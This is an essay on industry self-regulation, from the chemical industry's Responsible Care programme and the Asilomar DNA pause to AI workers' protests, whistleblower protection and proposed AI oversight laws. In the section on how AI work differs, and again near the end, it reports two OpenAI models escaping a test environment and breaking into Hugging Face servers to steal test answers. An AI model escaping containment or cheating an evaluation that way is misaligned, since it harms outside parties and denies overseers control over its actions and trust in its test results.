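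### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere feared for their reputations. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, responded by requiring all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada.

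Its six codes contained more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours. They specified what companies had to manage but set no limits on emissions. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste but could do so by using less office paper. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

| | INPO around 2010 | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
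|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All 26 nuclear operators | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms studied |
| Who checked them | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | The companies themselves, with some peer review from 1996 |
| Who learned the results | Fellow chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC | The trade association |
| What a bad performer could lose | Standing, cheap insurance, executives' jobs and permission to operate | Standing and, in theory, membership |

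King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members became cleaner. It used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of emissions that manufacturers must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported.

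Larger companies, better-known companies and those whose plants emitted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants, but the gap was only about a ninth of the usual spread in companies' yearly results. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left the programme. The evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down.

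The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, or made the easiest cuts earlier.

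These results fit Wheeler's fear that bad practitioners will sign a code to look like good ones. Dirtier companies may also have joined because they needed advice, but King and Lenox found little sign that the advice helped them catch up. They trace the weakness to the fact that a trade association can protect its members by improving their image without reducing pollution, whereas fishermen who stop one another from overfishing save the fish they depend on. Jennifer Nash similarly observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

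Later research reached an even less favourable result on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. They tried to separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joined, partly by using membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This method assumes that earlier membership affected later pollution only through the programme, which is hard to prove.

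The same two economists found better results for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. Members still had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit comes from a statistical model in which members would have had 4.31 without the program, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and a simpler comparison of matched plants gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

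Their explanation for the difference between safety and pollution is still plausible. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance premiums, so other chief executives were mostly reminding managers to do what was already profitable. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the database. Peer pressure seems to have worked better when a company bore much of the harm itself than when its neighbours did.

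### Responsible Care with outside certification

The trade association later strengthened the checks by requiring independent certification. It approved the requirement in 2002, to take effect in 2005, and every member had to obtain a first certificate, valid for three years, by the end of 2007. King and Lenox had called for checks by "informed outsiders", so the requirement was a chance to test whether such checks would work.

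*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change at 821 plants and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

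These studies do not prove that certification had no effect. Serious accidents are rare, and an earlier version of the second study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), included only 150 over 16 years, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. That version also found no clear safety benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010. Any early benefit may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

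Certification brought in outside auditors but carried little penalty. The auditors checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company can document its procedures well while emitting as much as before. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the trade association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. Antitrust law may have made it cautious about doing so. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

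The government's emissions database let outsiders compare companies, which they could not have done with the companies' own progress reports. But no authority used the data to penalise members that broke Responsible Care's promises. Non-members cut their emissions at least as fast, so much of the decade's improvement would probably have happened without the programme. It is less clear how much would have happened without the law that made emissions public.

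### The pause in genetic experiments

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the summer of 1973, about 140 leading biologists met in New Hampshire and heard about a technique that made this much easier. Some feared that it could produce bacteria that spread disease. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the group voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the Academy passed the problem back to molecular biologists by appointing one of them, Paul Berg, to lead a committee.

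In July 1974 the committee asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments, including some that would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into new bacteria. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, this pause was unprecedented in basic research, and it worked. Nobody inspected laboratories to check compliance, but no important breach came to light. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and a scientist who broke the pause could not have published the results without revealing the breach. The pause lasted only about seven months, so obeying it was a much smaller sacrifice for a researcher than giving up the work altogether.

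In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could resume if scientists matched their precautions to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, riskier ones needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous would have to wait. Some scientists resisted any rules. Participants later recalled that lawyers helped to change minds by explaining researchers' liability for accidents.

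The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, put many of the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, so they applied even to scientists who had never agreed to the pause. The NIH withdrew some of the funding of Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. Private companies were outside the NIH's control, although many said they would comply.

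The scientists supplied an early warning and a way to classify experiments that officials could not easily have written by themselves, and the NIH added a lasting penalty. Without the guidelines, competition would probably have eroded the agreement as the technique became easier and more valuable.

Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) notes that officials relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. Most of the experiments may have been safe all along. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can hold back briefly when they do not know the risk, but it does not show that their restraint averted a disaster.

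### Who defined the risk

The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on whether dangerous organisms might escape from a laboratory. They left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. This made agreement easier, because molecular biologists could say something useful about containment and had only a few days to reach a decision. But it also meant that the people who wanted to do the research decided which objections to discuss.

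In a history of the meeting, Katja Grace describes the participants as mostly scientists. Journalists attended, but the people who would live near the laboratories had no representatives. These residents were in much the same position as rejected loan applicants in the credit case. Another article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, written five decades later, argues that Asilomar's main legacy was a model in which scientists secure public trust by regulating themselves, and it criticizes that model.

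The NIH did not fully correct this problem. It funded the research it regulated, so it had its own reasons to want the work to continue. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have put recombinant DNA under federal law, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. In 1978 the government did add more people from outside science to the committee that advised the NIH on the guidelines.

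Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took part through their city government. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council was debating a ban that would have stopped the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council instead paused the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a nun but no molecular biologists, to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with a few safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the city made them law in 1977.

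## Refusal and oversight in AI development

AI workers have boycotted a university, protested against their employers' military contracts and, in July 2026, asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown. Boycotts and protests have sometimes changed what one organisation does, but military customers have usually found another supplier. Employees who report safety concerns outside their company have little legal protection. Formal oversight was growing by December 2026, but it covered companies and their models. No law in the United States or the European Union required individuals to hold a licence to develop AI.

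### How AI work differs from other technical work

Most people who build large AI models are employees, so they do not choose their colleagues or customers. An engineer who objects to a contract can argue against it, ask for a transfer, speak publicly or resign.

Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. In theory they could act as gatekeepers, as browser makers do for certificates, but a company that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. An employee who resigns on principle also has few comparable employers to choose from.

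Outsiders seldom see AI developers' work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Practitioners elsewhere could hardly have responded to a breach that OpenAI itself had not yet recognised.

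Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run or alter the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of overseeing models in use and found that large providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial service. But people who retrain an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a technically capable state. Refusal has a similar limit, because if every data team turned down the lender's credit model, the lender could download an open-weight model and have it write the code.

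### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a centre for military AI research with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

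The president gave that assurance almost at once, and Walsh called off the boycott within a week. The boycott had several advantages over most refusals. The signatories included some of the best-known people in the field, whose cooperation a research university values, and they gave up very little by taking part. Their demand was specific, and one person had the authority to meet it. Walsh could also announce clearly that the boycott was over, whereas the American Medical Association made no such clear announcement when it dropped its rule against chiropractors.

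The boycott's effect on autonomous weapons is harder to judge. KAIST said it had never intended to build them, and the centre stayed open. Nobody outside KAIST checked what it did afterwards, and Hanwha could hire engineers elsewhere. The boycott produced a public promise that critics could cite if KAIST broke it, but may not have changed any research.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, the US Defense Department started Project Maven to identify people and objects in drone footage with machine learning. When Google's role became widely known inside the company, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned.

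In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, which expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

The protest changed Google's conduct at a time when skilled researchers were scarce and the contract was small. Google's share was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than 0.01% of its revenue that year, although managers had hoped for much more later. Maven continued with other companies. In 2024 the army awarded Palantir, a data analysis company, a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

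In February 2025, Google removed the passage about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. No outside body had to approve the change. By contrast, after American medical editors demanded that clinical trials be registered, Congress turned much of their norm into law, so one journal could not abolish it.

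Staff also seem to have lost leverage. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said the employees had disrupted its offices, while the protest organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

### When the company refuses

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

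The employees were trying to prevent the same kind of replacement that had made the Maven protest ineffective. If all three companies had refused the same uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept their terms, use weaker models or pay for its own. But OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

OpenAI said its agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the refusal may have helped change what the military could buy, even though another company made the sale. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because they do not know how the Pentagon uses the models or how OpenAI would respond to a breach. Anthropic lost the work, and its customer penalised it for refusing.

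### Whether refusal raises costs

A refusal makes things harder for its target if the work stops, slows down, becomes more expensive or continues on stricter terms. Otherwise, it only changes who does the work.

| Refusal | What happened to the work | What the people refusing gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and KAIST | The centre continued after its president ruled out some weapons | Almost nothing, for less than a week |
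| Google staff and Maven | Other companies took over, and the programme grew | About a dozen resigned; Google gave up the contract |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | OpenAI made an agreement with limits it described as similar | Anthropic lost the business and received the risk designation |

Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but there is no public estimate of by how much. The programme's later growth does not show whether there was a delay, because it might have grown faster with Google.

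When engineers resign, the resulting delay probably costs a company more than hiring replacements. Suppose 30 of the 100 engineers on an AI project resign, and the project will earn $250 million a year. Replacing them immediately at $200,000 each would cost the company $6 million, while a six-month delay would cost it $125 million. Employees therefore have the most influence when nobody else can quickly do their work, especially if a competitor is close behind.

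AI is changing which employees' refusal would matter. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that relies on models for most of its programming may hardly notice the loss of an ordinary engineer. The few people who decide which experiments to run could become harder to replace, at least until models make those decisions too.

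Resignations can make the next refusal less likely. Suppose the only 30 engineers who object to a project resign, and just 5 percent of the people willing to replace them have similar doubts. The project would then have one or two objectors instead of 30. Engineers who stay can still argue, collect evidence and warn others, unless the company dismisses them for it.

### Asking the government to act

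On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. They worried that AI systems could design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. As Nolan notes, the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

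GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 by the next day.

Many signatories explained why they wanted a government involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slow down. The ten teams that were offered unfair credit models faced the same problem.

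Signing may still have helped change expectations. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in different companies, and in China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. But the signatories disagreed about what should follow. One wanted binding regulation immediately, while another insisted that the United States should not slow down as its competitors advanced.

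The signatures on the open letter are weak evidence of what people would sacrifice. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed its goal. Most employees therefore had little reason to fear punishment. Even so, 267 people, or 24 percent, signed anonymously. Some may have valued their privacy, but others may have doubted that signing was safe.

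The physicists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative promised to refuse its money, but the programme could continue without them. AI employees are closer to the work they want to slow, so refusal by enough of them could have much more effect, but they made no such promise. A conditional pledge would reduce the risk of acting alone, because employees would stop certain work only if a stated share of their counterparts at every leading company also stopped. It would need to define that work and include a trustworthy way to count participants.

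### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

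The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

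The public cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled and Korbak said he had received no further details. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. A company also has good reason to keep some information secret, including security weaknesses that criminals could exploit.

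The dismissals could discourage others from raising safety concerns even if OpenAI was justified. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about the case had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with an outside evaluator, but not exactly what OpenAI forbids, may say as little as possible, even about concerns they are allowed to report.

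An independent hearing could have reduced this uncertainty. Before Missouri's engineering board revoked the licences of the Hyatt Regency engineers, a separate commission heard the evidence and published its reasons. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the confidentiality policy, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty itself. It had also invited METR in, so METR's access depended on the company it was evaluating.

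### Protection for whistleblowers

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses these cases to argue for a federal law written for AI workers.

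American whistleblower law protects private employees mostly when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. A dangerous AI model may not break any law, so an employee who warns the government about it may have no protection.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | Legal violations and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public | In force |
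| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | Legal violations and substantial and specific dangers, including to national security | Proposed as of August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including many contractors | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, among other laws | In force |

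California's AI law counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a dangerous test result may therefore have to rely on older laws.

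SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. The main recipients are the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act on the report. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, even when the company has hired them. The law might therefore do little to protect an employee fired over contact with an evaluator.

Retaliation is also hard to prove, because employers usually hold the records that would show why they dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputed. The federal proposals would help somewhat by protecting anyone who reasonably believed there was a danger and by stopping companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

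Whistleblower protection works much like a promise by a norm's adherents to hire anyone dismissed for following it. Employees risk less by disobeying a harmful order, because a court can award them lost pay or reinstate them. The protection also helps officials learn about breaches that neither they nor other companies could see on their own.

### Oversight of companies and models

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later, so the companies had to choose auditors before knowing what standards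 those auditors would apply.

The chemical industry's experience is a reason for caution about the AI accord, which is also voluntary. Outside certification under Responsible Care had no clear effect on emissions or accidents, partly because companies lost little by doing badly. However, the government has shown that it can act against AI developers. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model. The administration therefore resembled a backstop regulator, though it had published few rules.

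Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

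An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. Placing government evaluators inside companies would do the most to overcome secrecy, because it would not depend on an employee coming forward.

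The EU's AI Act is already law, but it leaves many details to industry. A European standards committee, whose members come largely from companies, writes the technical standards that explain how to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that universities and civil society groups may take part but often lack the money or do not know they can. Companies' involvement has some value because they understand the technology, but it also lets them influence how strict their own rules will be.

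A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in the nine-month drafting process, which had independent chairs, although critics said leading American companies had privileged access near the end. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused. The code often leaves companies to choose and justify the measures they consider appropriate. This makes it hard for them to comply by doing the bare minimum to meet a fixed threshold, but regulators will also find it hard to prove a breach.

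The act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the company that puts the credit model into service under its own name must check it for bias and document the result. The company can generally certify its own compliance for this kind of system. Lawmakers postponed these duties until December 2027 when the standards ran late. After that, regulators could order the company to correct or withdraw the model, but they could not stop the second team's leader from building another one for a different lender.

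### Licences for models, companies and people

Proposals to "license AI developers" nearly always concern companies or their models. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing companies. The MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model. None of these plans includes exams or a register for individual practitioners.

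Proposals that cover individuals have come mainly from researchers and professional bodies. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* recommends national registers of developers, and BCS wants a register of people in high-stakes technology jobs. Neither proposal has led to compulsory licensing.

Regulating companies puts the penalty on whoever keeps most of the profit, and it spares legislators from deciding who counts as an AI developer.

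A manager at an AI company who orders staff to hide a test result can move to another company with no professional record of the breach, and the staff cannot refuse on the grounds that obeying would cost them their licences. Under British financial law, regulators must approve a bank's senior managers and can fine or ban any who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. A similar rule for AI would be a compromise, covering perhaps a few dozen people at each company and leaving ordinary engineers unlicensed.

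### What practitioners can do at work

Many practitioners lack the training and support to follow existing norms, let alone enforce them. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that awareness had grown and companies had made work on fairness, safety and similar concerns more routine. Companies had also adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but these often did not suit the product or the way a team worked.

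This supports Wheeler's view that good intentions are not enough. A data scientist who does not know how to test a credit model for bias cannot use the result as grounds for refusing to deploy it. Another may know how to run the test but have a manager who allows no time for it. Refusal would help only in the second case, and only if the data scientist could risk angering the manager.

The research does not show how often practitioners refuse or what happens when they do. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80 percent included Americans, and nine included people from Asia. Studies that recruit people through their current employers will tend to miss those who resigned over an ethical dispute.

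### Why scientists do not disclose their use of AI

Scientific publishing has tested an AI norm on a large scale. Since 2023, every major publisher has required authors to disclose when they use AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1 to 2 percent of papers in the fields measured contain a disclosure. Nobody knows exactly how many authors use AI, but if 15 percent did and 1.5 percent of papers disclosed it, nine in ten users would be failing to disclose.

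Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped write it. Disclosure benefits everyone, for example by making peer review more reliable, but the author who discloses gets the lower rating. Authors who use AI without disclosing it therefore free-ride on those who disclose it.

Undisclosed use of AI is also hard to catch. An editor can see that a drug trial has no registration number, but a paper whose author hid the use of AI looks the same as one whose author used none. Wheeler's proposal that practitioners advertise their ignorance would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Trial registration and AI disclosure both began as conditions that journals set for publication, so the difference in compliance is probably due largely to how easily editors can detect a breach. Confusion may explain some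 of the rest, since an author who used AI only to correct grammar may not think it worth mentioning.

Castellacci and colleagues recommend disclosure that is mandatory, standardised and verifiable, with more detail for riskier uses such as statistical analysis. Verification is the difficult part, because the publishers' rules were already formally mandatory. Research funders could attach penalties to their grants, as the National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA, but they would still need evidence. Scientists seem open to outside help, as 85 percent of the 6,215 researchers in one survey wanted regulatory guidance on AI.

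### A veto instead of a resignation

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving researchers and affected communities formal power to veto the transfer or deployment of AI research when they identify a credible risk, such as use in weapons or abusive surveillance. A veto would stop a project that others could finish if a researcher only resigned. It would not cover research or publication in general. A committee would use it only for reasons set out in advance, people could appeal, and the rules would forbid retaliation.

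Universities could write such a veto into their research contracts, and funders could make it a condition of their grants. The proposal would also give civil rights advocates and people under surveillance the same voting power as technical experts. That answers the objection that practitioners in both Wheeler's network and the Asilomar meeting judged risks that fell largely on others.

The paper's numbers do not show that a veto would work, because its model assumes the veto's effect. In the model, six organisations share responsibility for a project, and each has a 95 percent chance of coordinating. Without a veto, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13 percent. With a veto, the model sets that share at 100 percent. Similarly, competing organisations without a veto settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the modeller chooses their level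 of restraint when there is a veto.

Precedents from other fields are more useful. Institutional review boards can stop an experiment on human subjects at an American university, and a researcher who ignores them puts the university's federal funding at risk. The paper's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is weaker because the agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations but cannot itself make a country comply.

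A veto at one organisation would not bind its competitors, so the Pentagon could still have taken Maven elsewhere. A veto could matter more where a company has already promised to stop. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pausing development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk before adequate controls exist. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the models in the Hugging Face incident might have reached that level. OpenAI restricted access to the unreleased model but did not confirm whether it had met the threshold. The policy leaves that judgment to OpenAI, the company that would have to pause. An independent committee with a veto could make the judgment instead.
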